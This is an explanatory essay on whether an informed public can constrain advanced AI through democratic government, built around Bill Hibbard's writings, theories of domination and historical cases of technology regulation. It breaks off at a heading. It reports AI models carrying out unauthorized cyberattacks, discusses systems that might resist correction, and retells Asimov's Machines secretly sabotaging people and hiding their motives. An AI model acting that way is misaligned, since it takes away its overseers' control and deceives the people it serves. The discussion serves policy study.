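# Whether an informed public can constrain advanced AI through democratic government

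## The claim and the steps it depends on

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The few companies that build these models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The models now work through long technical problems largely on their own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting the long proof so that a computer can check every line. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that an OpenAI model for security work found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws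 in the Firefox web browser during testing.

Some people who build advanced AI systems say they could lose control of them. One reason is that the models increasingly do AI research themselves. El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, says OpenAI's researchers warn that this could make development in 2027 too fast for ordinary safety tools to keep up. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. It also notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

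In 2005, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that the public could keep superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) from ruling people or helping a small elite rule them. People would first have to learn what was coming, and then make democratic governments regulate how builders design the machines.

### Hibbard's argument

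The idea predates the essay that states it best. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column in a computer graphics periodical, predicted that people who understood the issues would approve of rules on the machines' motives. He pointed out that people approve of safety rules for cars and household chemicals because those rules make the products serve them better. The 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines* has a chapter on the subject, *Public Education and Control* (2002). According to the chapter's abstract, machines will promote the happiness of everyone only if the public understands the issues and asserts control over the machines' design.

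In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argues that intelligence is the ultimate source of power. In his account, humans rule other species because of their intelligence, and power among humans depends on intelligent inventions such as weapons, organization and persuasion. He pictures a superintelligence, roughly, by starting from the limit of about 200 people that a person can know well. A machine without that limit could know everybody and how they all affect one another, and could use that knowledge to predict and manipulate economic and political life.

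Then comes equality. Most places have ended slavery, democracies have replaced monarchies, and many countries have set up public schooling and welfare. Hibbard traced this trend to human social feelings and to the fact that people are all about equally intelligent. The second part sounds wrong until one takes his yardstick. By 2005 computers had matched the chess skill that sets Garry Kasparov apart from other people, while the skills that Kasparov shares with everybody were still far beyond them. On that scale the differences between people are marginal. (One can object that people were just as equal in intelligence under slavery and absolute monarchy, so the fact can't explain the trend by itself. But the argument only needs rough equality to be a condition for the trend, and that is easier to believe.)

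Machines much more intelligent than people would end that equality. They also offer an opportunity, because their designers can choose their motives. Societies have had to accept human nature as evolution made it, and communist attempts to create a "new man" failed. A government could require that machines value the long-term life satisfaction of all people, giving most of the weight to the worst off. This assumes that engineers can give a machine a chosen motive and that inspectors can tell whether they have succeeded, and neither is obvious in 2026. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that with the newest models it is "getting harder to understand why they’re doing what they’re doing."

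Hibbard argued that politics has to settle which motives the machines get, because when the stakes are high, each side in an ethical dispute uses whatever power it has. The countries that would build the machines first, he reasoned, were liberal democracies. In a democracy, the popular will determines policy when the public cares about an issue, and when the public doesn't care, lobbying by special interests usually determines it. If that is right, the outcome depends on whether people care. His central thesis is therefore that a critical issue is "public education about machine intelligence and creation of a broad public movement" in favour of regulating design.

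Hibbard wanted public research money to accompany the regulation, so that legal projects would advance faster than illegal ones, and treaties to extend the rules to other countries. He modeled the movement on the environmental and consumer safety movements and the campaigns against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In a mailing list message, *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that regulation should be tied to such a movement if it is to be effective. He didn't expect a calm debate, and the 2005 essay lists nine threats and opportunities that would compete for attention, including 100% unemployment, wealth without work, wars in which no citizens die, and virtual reality good enough to be addictive.

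Hibbard looked for a middle way between a ban and no regulation. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had called for society to give up intelligent machines, along with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Hibbard thought that people would find the benefits too hard to resist, and that advancing technology would make banned machines easier to build in secret. He expected regulated superintelligent machines to be good at finding illegal projects. To libertarians who saw any rule as interference with their rights, he replied that nearly everyone accepts rules on automatic weapons and artillery. But his argument against a ban also applies to regulation, because an organization that can hide a banned machine can also hide an unregulated one. The middle way therefore works only if the regulated machines are built first.

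### Where Hibbard himself saw trouble

Hibbard conceded in 2005 that the public might have too little time to act. Once machines design better machines, their intelligence might grow explosively, an event that the writer Vernor Vinge called the technological singularity. If this happens soon after AI first affects public life, Hibbard wrote, whoever controls the machines may control the world before an informed public has worked out a policy. He found some hope in how often complex technologies arrive late. A superintelligence would also need long contact with the human world to learn about it, and that contact would be hard to conceal.

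Three years later, in *Open Source AI*, Hibbard was more confident. He expected gradual progress up to human level, with plenty of time for the public to get used to talking computers and household robots, and then perhaps years or even decades before the explosion. Some of this has come true, since the public did meet talking computers first. He also believed that many politicians already knew what was coming and kept quiet for fear of alienating voters, and by December 2026 a senator was calling AI development a national emergency on the floor of the US Senate. His estimate of years or decades now looks much less safe. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted three jumps in ability in a single year, and OpenAI's warning about 2027 concerns the interval Hibbard was counting on.

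In the 2008 paper, Hibbard also argued for open-source AI, which means publishing the design so that anyone can study it. He started from the legal idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others, as officials do for voters and executives do for shareholders. The people who design and finance superhuman AI act for all of humanity, "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everyone. Agents are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual remedy is to let the people they represent see what they do. Hibbard also doubted that anybody could prove that a machine would stay friendly as it changed, and without a proof the next best thing is to have as many people as possible looking for flaws. Openness would also reassure voters that they, and experts they trust, had a part in the decision.

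He himself raised the obvious objection that a published design helps malicious and incompetent people build harmful machines. He answered that benign and competent people would have to build faster, and that their AIs would then hold the others in check. He thought AI was a poor comparison to nuclear weapons, which governments arguably succeed in keeping secret. In his view, an elite that used nuclear weapons would harm itself because they only destroy, while an elite that used AI selfishly would gain power and lose nothing.

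The point about elites still seems strong. The point about malicious builders depends on defence keeping up with attack, and the leading developers aren't relying on that. OpenAI offers its security model only to approved customers, and Anthropic lets only organizations it has vetted use the version of its newest model with weaker safeguards. TecAdmin notes that nobody outside the companies can download any of the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2026. Openness is also hard to combine with public control, because a government can't recall a design once people everywhere have copies.

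Hibbard tried to do some of the educating himself. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings, records two decades of talks, interviews and letters to editors, and a 2016 petition for transparent AI. It also records many failures, including an article on transparency that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* both rejected in May 2023. One man's rejections prove little about the public, but public education does need people to do it and outlets to publish it.

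Hibbard's doubts had grown by 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him in *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He still thought some form of regulation would be inevitable as the public learned about AI, but he worried about the details. The Dodd–Frank bill of 2010, which regulated American banks, ran to 848 pages, up from 37 in the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 on the same subject. He blamed the growth on regulated firms that wanted to lighten their burden. Firms resisting AI regulation would also have AI to help their many lawyers. The best counterweight he could name was an informed public that protects its own interests, as happened with car safety.

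Human IQ follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle. The sizes of things people make, such as trucks or computers, tend to follow a power law, in which a few are enormously larger than the rest. He expected the intelligence of artificial brains to follow a power law too, and thought an average person could never learn the languages that the most intelligent minds use. He told Muehlhauser that this would mean "effectively the end of democracy", and suggested that AI systems designed to weigh each individual's values might replace it. This is very different from the 2005 position. People would then be safe for as long as the machines kept weighing their values, and it is not clear what voters could do if the machines stopped.

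An older criticism of Hibbard was that he never said what the law should be. In 2003 he was arguing with the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that wanted to build safe AI by technical means. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes the institute's prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker, then challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, not on any confidence that he had all the answers. This is candid, but a grave danger doesn't show that any particular rule would reduce it. The Associated Press lists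 proposals now before Congress, such as continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory reports of incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system. Each still has to meet Yudkowsky's test of being detailed enough to enforce and improving the chances of a safe outcome.

### Six premises

Hibbard mostly described public control as *necessary* for a good outcome. The 2002 abstract uses the words "only if", and in 2015 he called an educated public "an essential element". The claim that an informed public *can* constrain advanced AI goes further. It means that voters' knowledge can lead to a democratic constraint, which is a limit that voters can impose, keep and change through elected government, and that binds those who oppose it. This claim depends on six premises.

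1. People can learn enough about advanced AI to judge what governments should do about it.
2. Once they have learned it, they want limits that fit the danger.
3. Their wishes become law, even against the opposition of those whom the law would bind.
4. The law comes in time, before AI or its owners are beyond its reach.
5. Governments enforce the law on companies, on the AI systems themselves and on developers in other countries.
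6. The public keeps its judgment and its power throughout, while AI grows more capable.

Hibbard supported these six premises very unevenly. He mostly took it as given that people can learn enough. To argue that they will then want fitting limits, he relied on the comparison with cars and household chemicals, products whose dangers people had already seen. The step from wishes to law rests on his sentence about the popular will and the lobbies, for which he offered no evidence in the essay. He defended the timing by citing the slowness of learning, and enforcement by citing public research money and treaties. The last premise is the one he came to doubt. It also differs from the other five because it has to hold at every stage, since a public that loses its judgment halfway can repeal a good law as easily as it passed it.

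A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. Suppose that each premise has an 80% chance of being true and that the six are independent, so that the truth of one makes no difference to the chance of the next. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. For an even chance overall, each step would need about 89%.

The steps are not independent, though, so the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on. Some of these conditional chances should be well above 80%, because a public that has learned a lot about AI and cares about it will push harder for a law and will notice when nobody enforces it. The speed of AI progress also affects nearly every step. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance slowly or quickly, and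 each step has a 95% chance in the slow case and a 65% chance in the fast one. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all six is about 41% (half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.65⁶). If the steps always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall chance, because success at one step can make another less likely. Careful public learning takes years, which leaves less time to pass a law. A frightening accident might produce a law within months, but that law might suit the last accident better than the next danger. If failures are spread out so that at least one step fails in every possible future, the overall chance could in principle be zero even with each step at 80%. The 26% is therefore an illustration of how doubts add up, not an estimate.

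The chain of steps also leaves out partial success. A law that binds only the largest companies, arrives late, or doesn't apply abroad may still prevent some harm, and a legislature that fails one year can usually try again. How much a partial success helps depends on the danger. A company's power over people comes in degrees, so even a weak law can reduce it. If the danger is a single superintelligent system that nobody can stop, a rule that restrains nine developers out of ten may only delay it a little. Disaster also doesn't necessarily follow if the chain fails, since developers might make their systems safe without pressure from voters.

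### Who makes the claim now, and who rejects it

Several of today's campaigners and legislators ask for more than Hibbard did. A group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that technology billionaires can't police themselves and that Congress has an obligation to legislate. Purser comes closest to Hibbard's mechanism. She is more hopeful about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because the public has become more engaged. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* points out that the developer Anthropic has proposed a safety law while continuing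 to release stronger models.

President Donald Trump does not want the government to hold the AI industry back, because he regards AI as critical to global competition and the American stock market. He has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

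## What "informed", "constrain" and "dominate" mean

Hibbard's *Abstract for “The Ethics of Artificial and Augmented Intelligence”* contains the shortest wording of the claim, that a public "educated in the issues and acting via democratic government" can keep artificial minds from reducing people to second-class citizens. People can agree with that sentence and mean very different things by it. A company that polls its users already satisfies a loose reading, while perhaps no public could satisfy a strict one.

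### Informed

An educated public might be one with textbook knowledge of AI: what a model's parameters are, how training adjusts them, and why the result is hard to inspect. If the claim requires this, it is almost certainly false, because most voters will never study the subject. But voters can support regulation without such knowledge. Most of those who supported car safety rules, Hibbard's favourite comparison, couldn't have designed a brake. Textbook knowledge isn't sufficient either, since an engineer who can train a model may have no idea what a law on reporting incidents would cost or who would have to follow it.

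Knowledge of the policy choice is closer to what the claim requires. A voter who has it knows the main options, roughly what each would do, who would pay for it, and how far the experts disagree. To judge the "kill switch" proposal now before Congress, for example, voters need to know that the company would hold the switch, which means the proposal by itself gives the public no power to shut down a model. They can judge it without knowing how the company would shut down thousands of running copies.

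Instead of studying an issue themselves, many people will follow a party, union, church or scientist they trust. Political scientists call the guidance these sources give a cue. A reliable cue lets people vote as they would have voted after studying the issue, so whoever gives it must understand the issue and want what those people want. With AI, the same person often doesn't meet both conditions, because many of those who understand the newest models best work for the companies that the law would bind.

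A fourth standard is enlightened preference, meaning what a person would want if fully informed. Researchers estimate it from surveys that ask for people's opinions and test their knowledge. They model how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar age, income, education and party, then predict how everyone would answer if they had a top score on the test. If 50% of a public wants a law and the model predicts 65%, the estimated effect of ignorance is 15 points. The quality of the estimate is limited by the test, which can't cover facts nobody knows yet, including some of the most important ones about superintelligence.

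The claim requires votes to come close to enlightened preference on the broad choice of whether to bind developers, how tightly, and who should hold the power. People can get there by studying the issue or by following cues from others. If cues count, it is much easier to believe that people can learn enough, but whether they want suitable limits then depends on the people they follow, who must also stay independent of AI and its owners.

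Enlightened preference is open to abuse. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticizes a picture of democracy in which the good majority secretly shares one's own values, or would share them "if they could be led to the light". Isaiah Berlin had a similar worry about freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes him as saying that people whom others coerce for their own good are still coerced, whatever they would supposedly have willed. An estimate of enlightened preference can therefore test whether a vote served the voters, but officials who enacted the estimate over the voters' heads would be practising guardianship, the rule of a qualified few. (Defining an informed person as one who wants strict limits is worse still, since it makes the second premise true by definition.)

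### Constrain

A public can advise developers, elect people who promise limits, obtain a binding law, or hold the power to stop a project altogether, and these differ greatly in strength. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal, in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever accepts the inputs also decides which questions are open to the public. When investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, Lazar and Pascal expect that money to determine its agenda, whatever its legal form. They most want to ask the public whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as the median human.

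*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for such differences. The scale, called the Democracy Levels, grades how much decision-making power an organization has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or a panel of citizens chosen by lot. The paper's running example is a set of rules on how an AI system may persuade people.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | The rules on persuasion |
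|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs | A panel recommends, and the company interprets |
| L2 | Specifies | A panel writes rules that apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the panel's rules if they are feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever a fixed condition arises, such as the release of a new model |
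| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

The complaint about agendas still applies at L3, where the company has to obey the answer but chooses when to ask and what to ask about. It stops applying only at L4 and L5, and only within the chosen subject. A company could give up all control of its rules on persuasion and still decide alone whether to build the next model.

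Elections and laws come from outside the company, but they don't always give the public power over its projects. A politician's promise to limit AI doesn't bind the industry, and the politician can break it. A law does bind the industry, but one that only requires developers to report incidents doesn't stop any project. A licensing law that lets an authority refuse permission gives the public's representatives the power to stop one.

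A democratic constraint therefore requires at least a binding law, though advice and promises may lead to one. An ordinary law may be enough for harms that later laws can repair. But if nobody could switch off the finished system, the public needs the power to stop the project before it is finished. Weaker definitions of "constrain" make it easier to prove that an informed public can constrain AI, but the claim is then of little use in that case.

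Lazar and Pascal go further and call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for private companies to pursue AGI unilaterally. That seems too hasty, since democracies let companies do most things without a vote. A public that could halt a project next month is still in control of it, even if it prefers not to. The same point about unused power underlies the best-known modern account of domination.

### Dominate

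That account comes from Philip Pettit, the leading philosopher of contemporary republicanism (a theory of freedom unrelated to the American party). As Hamilton (2025) reports in *Digital Domination*, Pettit wrote in 1996 that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. Republicans find it absurd to call slaves fairly free because their master is kind and mostly leaves them alone, or to say that a slave becomes freer by learning to read the master's moods. Both would follow if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Joseph Priestley made a similar argument about the lightly taxed American colonies, which was that a power able to compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

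Much power passes this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Pettit's example of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her the keys when she asks for them, but he does so on her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her. A state can likewise have power over its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. For Pettit, that control includes being able to contest what the state does, which requires public reasons for decisions, a way for everyone to raise objections, and an impartial forum to hear them.

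Philosophers disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Some say it stops being arbitrary once rules or goals known to everyone reliably control it. Others say the people subject to it must control it themselves. The difference is large for AI because a superintelligence that faithfully followed a published code would satisfy the first view even if voters could not amend the code. The second view fits Hibbard's claim better, since he wanted the public to assert control.

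Critics of Pettit object that domination is just the risk of interference under another name. He answers that people with a very kind master are still dominated, even though their master is unlikely to interfere with them. This will persuade only those who already feel that something is wrong with having a kind master. Anyone who doesn't can regard a reliably harmless superintelligence as no threat to freedom. Even if Pettit is right, freedom from domination is one good among several. Parents have much arbitrary power over their children, and few people would abolish the family to end it, although laws on children's rights have usefully reduced it.

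Hibbard's 2005 list of threats includes machines that rule "for themselves or more likely for a human elite", and social decay in a dependent and idle population. It helps to consider these threats separately.

It isn't obvious that an AI system can dominate anyone. Hamilton reports an argument by the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so can't be dominators, and that they may even free people from the moods and biases of officials. Sparks and Jayaram add the condition that people can challenge the results, because otherwise an algorithm may just transmit its creators' will. The argument is less convincing for a system that pursues a goal for days and might resist correction than for a formula that approves loans. Whether such a system has a will is an open question, but people who couldn't overrule it would be in much the same position either way.

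The owners of AI systems can dominate people whether or not the machines have wills of their own. Hamilton describes a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window, so that targeted advertisements don't give the secret away to his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour because of what the advertising system could do. This domination is mild, since he can escape it with a click. Hamilton also argues that companies and foreign parties can use such algorithms to influence elections, and that the companies operate across borders and innovate faster than states can hold them to account.

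The dependent population is harder to classify. Lazar and Pascal expect a temptation to let AGI first carry out the tasks of government, then choose the tasks, and finally set the priorities. Andrew Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, describes how an algorithm's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, until the clerk who works with it seldom overrides it, partly because the clerk has forgotten how. He cites the Netherlands, where automated checks on welfare benefits contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. Some researchers call the wider process gradual disempowerment.

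Pettit's definition of domination requires a dominator, and there may not be one when people drift into depending on AI without anyone choosing that outcome. Strictly speaking, people who merely depend on AI aren't yet dominated. But they can no longer refuse it without serious loss, so whoever controls the systems gains power over them without having to seize it. Republican theorists say something similar about poverty, which can drive people to submit to an exploitative employer. Dependence, control by owners and unsafe models also need different remedies. Making a model safer doesn't reduce its owner's power, and breaking up the owner's company doesn't teach a clerk who relies on the model to overrule it.

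### Four cases

Suppose that a president and several AI companies agree on voluntary safety rules, as they did at the White House in September 2026. Voters chose the president, so they have some influence. But a company can break a voluntary promise without a legal penalty, and a company that never signed has promised nothing, so the public has constrained nobody. The accord may have some force if the companies expect a law to follow a breach, but that force comes from the legislature. Otherwise the public depends on the companies' goodwill, as the slaves of the kind master do, though the domination is only partial because ordinary laws on fraud or injury still limit what the companies can do to the public. An accord could also give the president arbitrary power over the companies, if he can interpret it as he likes without having to give anyone a reason.

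A town can block a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI models, if its vote against the project is binding. This constrains the company, but the company can build elsewhere and may still release its next model on schedule. Unless so many towns refuse that developers run short of sites, the vote does not constrain advanced AI, and the residents remain as exposed as before to those who own it.

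The town's majority might also dominate its minority. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every proposed building, and he doubts a mosque would be approved. He sees the same danger when campaigners say "no one" wants data centres, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. The comparison is imperfect, because worship is a basic right and a data centre uses water and land that neighbours may want for something else, though Masley believes data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industries do. Still, Pettit would agree that the losers need somewhere to contest the decision, and that losing a vote doesn't mean the winners dominate them if they have such a place.

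The nearest real example of a company consulting a thousand users about its model's rules is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which asked a roughly representative group of Americans, rather than its users, to propose and rate principles for a model. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. They rate this as arguably L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting principles, and L3 if it had made a binding commitment. Meta's Community Forums on AI are also at L1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, but its opinions on general policy are only advice, and it was not designed to represent the public.

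The people in such a group may become very well informed, and they may improve the model. But they only advise the company and don't constrain it, so its power over everyone else stays the same. An advisory body also lasts only as long as the company wants it. In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, recalls an ethics board at Google with nine outside members. They had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. After a campaign against one conservative member, the board fell apart within a week, and Google lost interest in the idea.

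Ovadya and colleagues defend democratic processes inside companies because developers know more than governments, can act faster and operate across borders. They see these processes as one part of a larger system that includes regulation. But they also tell companies that such processes cost much less than complying with regulation after the fact or a forced break-up. That could encourage a company to offer consultation in the hope of avoiding a law. Even an L3 commitment would become a democratic constraint only if voters could hold the company to it through the law.

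In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), set in 2052, four supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy, and people enjoy peace and plenty. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, looks into some apparent errors. As Sorota retells it, he learns that the Machines made the errors on purpose, to frustrate people working against them. These people will never find out why their plans failed or how to seek redress. The Machines have concluded that they can best protect humanity by keeping certain decisions from it.

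Voters in this world still choose a leader, but he can't change the world's course, so the public constrains nothing. The public is also dominated, however well it lives, because unlike Andrea it can't ask for the keys back. The Machines fail even the looser test of publicly known rules, since they hide their motives. Publishing those motives would fix that failure, but "a decision explained is still a decision imposed," as Sorota puts it, so the public would still be dominated and would still constrain nothing.

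Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, reaches the same conclusion about any friendly superintelligence. He argues that citizens can ultimately check a government by overthrowing it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live like the pets of a kind owner. He allows that people might be free if the machine were designed so that it could not want to act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and notes that fixed motives would preserve any mistake in how the machine understood those interests.

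Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument may go too far. If the superintelligence is replaced with a perfectly good God, the same premises imply that people should want God not to exist. Anyone who would like there to be a God must therefore reject one of the premises, perhaps the one that people should never want to be dominated. But the God Luck describes is good by nature, while a machine would be good only if its designers had succeeded. Luck also does not deny here that the Machines dominate people, and disputes only how bad that would be.

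The dispute affects Hibbard directly, because he wanted governments to require machines to be motivated by everyone's happiness, which is close to the motive Asimov gave the Machines. Such a law might well prevent cruelty and rule by an elite. Whether it prevents domination depends on whether voters could still amend the machines' values once the machines were far more capable than the government that passed the law.

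## When the public has limited a technology before

Hibbard compared the movement he wanted to earlier ones for the environment, consumer safety and weapons control. For intelligent weapons in particular, he advised campaigners to learn from the successes and failures of efforts to ban chemical and biological weapons, but he didn't go through that history himself. Even with car safety, a fairly easy case, cars had been killing Americans for more than sixty years when Congress passed national standards in 1966. A society can survive a delay like that with cars, so better tests for AI are technologies that people had to decide about when they had seen the worst harm only once or could only imagine it.

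### Gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. Critics feared that an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. After a local weekly ran an exposé, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two hearings before overflowing audiences. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and set up a board of residents to study the matter.

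None of the members had done biological research. The local newspaper Cambridge Day counts seven, including a physician, a scholar of urban development, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The journalist's history *From Controversy to Cure* counts nine. The members met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research.

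A unanimous verdict could just mean that the members deferred to whoever argued best. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. Better evidence that the members learned comes from George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research. In The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*, both say that the board impressed them, and Wald credits it with "sober judgement".

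The council passed the resulting law 9–0 on February 7, 1977, less than eight months after the first hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought hard for a complete ban, voted for it. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone doing such research in the city and prohibited the most hazardous class of experiments. A new city committee was to visit laboratories and receive reports of violations. Institutions had to try to find out whether altered bacteria were surviving in their workers' guts. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

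The ordinance also dealt sensibly with change. The city's rules followed any change the NIH made to its guidelines, but if the NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city committee still had to approve it. Three years later, when some residents wanted rules for companies that would use the technique in manufacturing, the council recalled the dormant board to study the question (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

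This was a democratic constraint, and the people who recommended it had studied the issue thoroughly. But the law changed little for those it bound, because the NIH had already written most of the rules, and Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could still do most of the work they wanted to do. The case therefore gives much more support to the premise that ordinary people can learn enough than to the premise that their wishes become law against determined opposition. The board was also just a handful of residents who had four months to study the issue, and most of Cambridge relied on its judgment.

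### Austria's unused reactor, 1978

Austria's conservative government approved a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1969, but a public debate about its dangers didn't begin until 1976, according to the House of Austrian History's page *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*. Doctors had objected to the health risks in a 1969 memorandum that hardly anyone noticed, the historian Christian Forstner writes in a volume on nuclear power in five countries, edited by Astrid Mignon Kirchhof. By the time the debate began, Bruno Kreisky's Social Democratic government had nearly finished the plant. The trade unions, industry and the chamber of commerce all supported it, according to *Before the Referendum*, a history on the plant's own website.

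From October 1976, the government tried to educate the public by holding events in Austrian cities where experts from both sides took questions. Forstner calls the campaign a fiasco. About a thousand people came to the Vienna event, 90% of them opponents, and no discussion was possible. The campaign also prompted the scattered opposition groups to unite. It shows that public education can fail to produce orderly discussion, although shouting at a meeting is poor evidence of what people at home learned.

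When the conservatives refused to share responsibility for starting the plant, Kreisky called a referendum, which he expected to win. On November 5, 1978, 50.47% voted No on a turnout of 64%. hdgö's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant* puts the margin at 30,000 votes. It also reports that members of the conservative party campaigned harder against the plant after Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of the No votes may have been votes against him. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE disputes this, citing a poll of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980 in which 52.5% still rejected the plant. But the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which happened between the referendum and the poll, probably changed some minds, so the poll can't show whether people in 1978 were voting against the plant or against Kreisky.

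The result held regardless. About a month after the vote, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power and required a two-thirds majority and another referendum to repeal the ban. Kreisky and his successor kept looking for a way to open the plant until 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster ended such plans the next year. In 1999 the ban became part of the constitution. Opposition to nuclear power had won by less than one percentage point, but *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria* describes it as something people now regard as typically Austrian.

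Similar votes elsewhere turned out differently. The Swiss rejected an anti-nuclear initiative in early 1979 by 51.2% to 48.8%, according to the referendum database Swissvotes. Every option in Sweden's 1980 referendum promised to phase out nuclear power eventually, but the vote was only advisory. Parliament chose a later phase-out, and in 2010 it allowed new reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but a government announced ten new reactors in 2008, and only the Fukushima accident and a second referendum stopped them. A few thousand votes can decide whether there is a limit at all. How long a limit lasts seems to depend on how hard it is to repeal and whether accidents keep renewing public fear.

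### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The first large shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996. That year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of telling them that beef was safe, which left European shoppers distrustful of official assurances about food. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their products, and in late 1998 European Union governments stopped approving new modified crops. The EU passed stricter labelling and tracing laws in 2003 and resumed approvals the next year. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban the growing of a modified crop that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so. EU farmers now grow only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

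So the limits came quickly and have lasted for more than a quarter of a century, even though the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the halt in approvals had broken trade rules. But they have a large gap, because Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soy a year to feed its animals. The public restrained European farmers and the companies that sell them seed, while the technology kept spreading in the Americas. A country that banned the training of frontier models but let its citizens use foreign ones would be in a similar position.

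It's doubtful that this public was informed. Around 2000, Eurobarometer, the Union's regular opinion survey, included the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified tomatoes do. Only about a third of respondents knew it was false. Textbook knowledge isn't the standard that matters most, since a voter can oppose a crop for reasons unrelated to genes, such as distrust of the companies or worry about small farms. Still, the case is much better evidence that a public can constrain a technology than that learning about a technology leads people to constrain it.

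### The nuclear freeze

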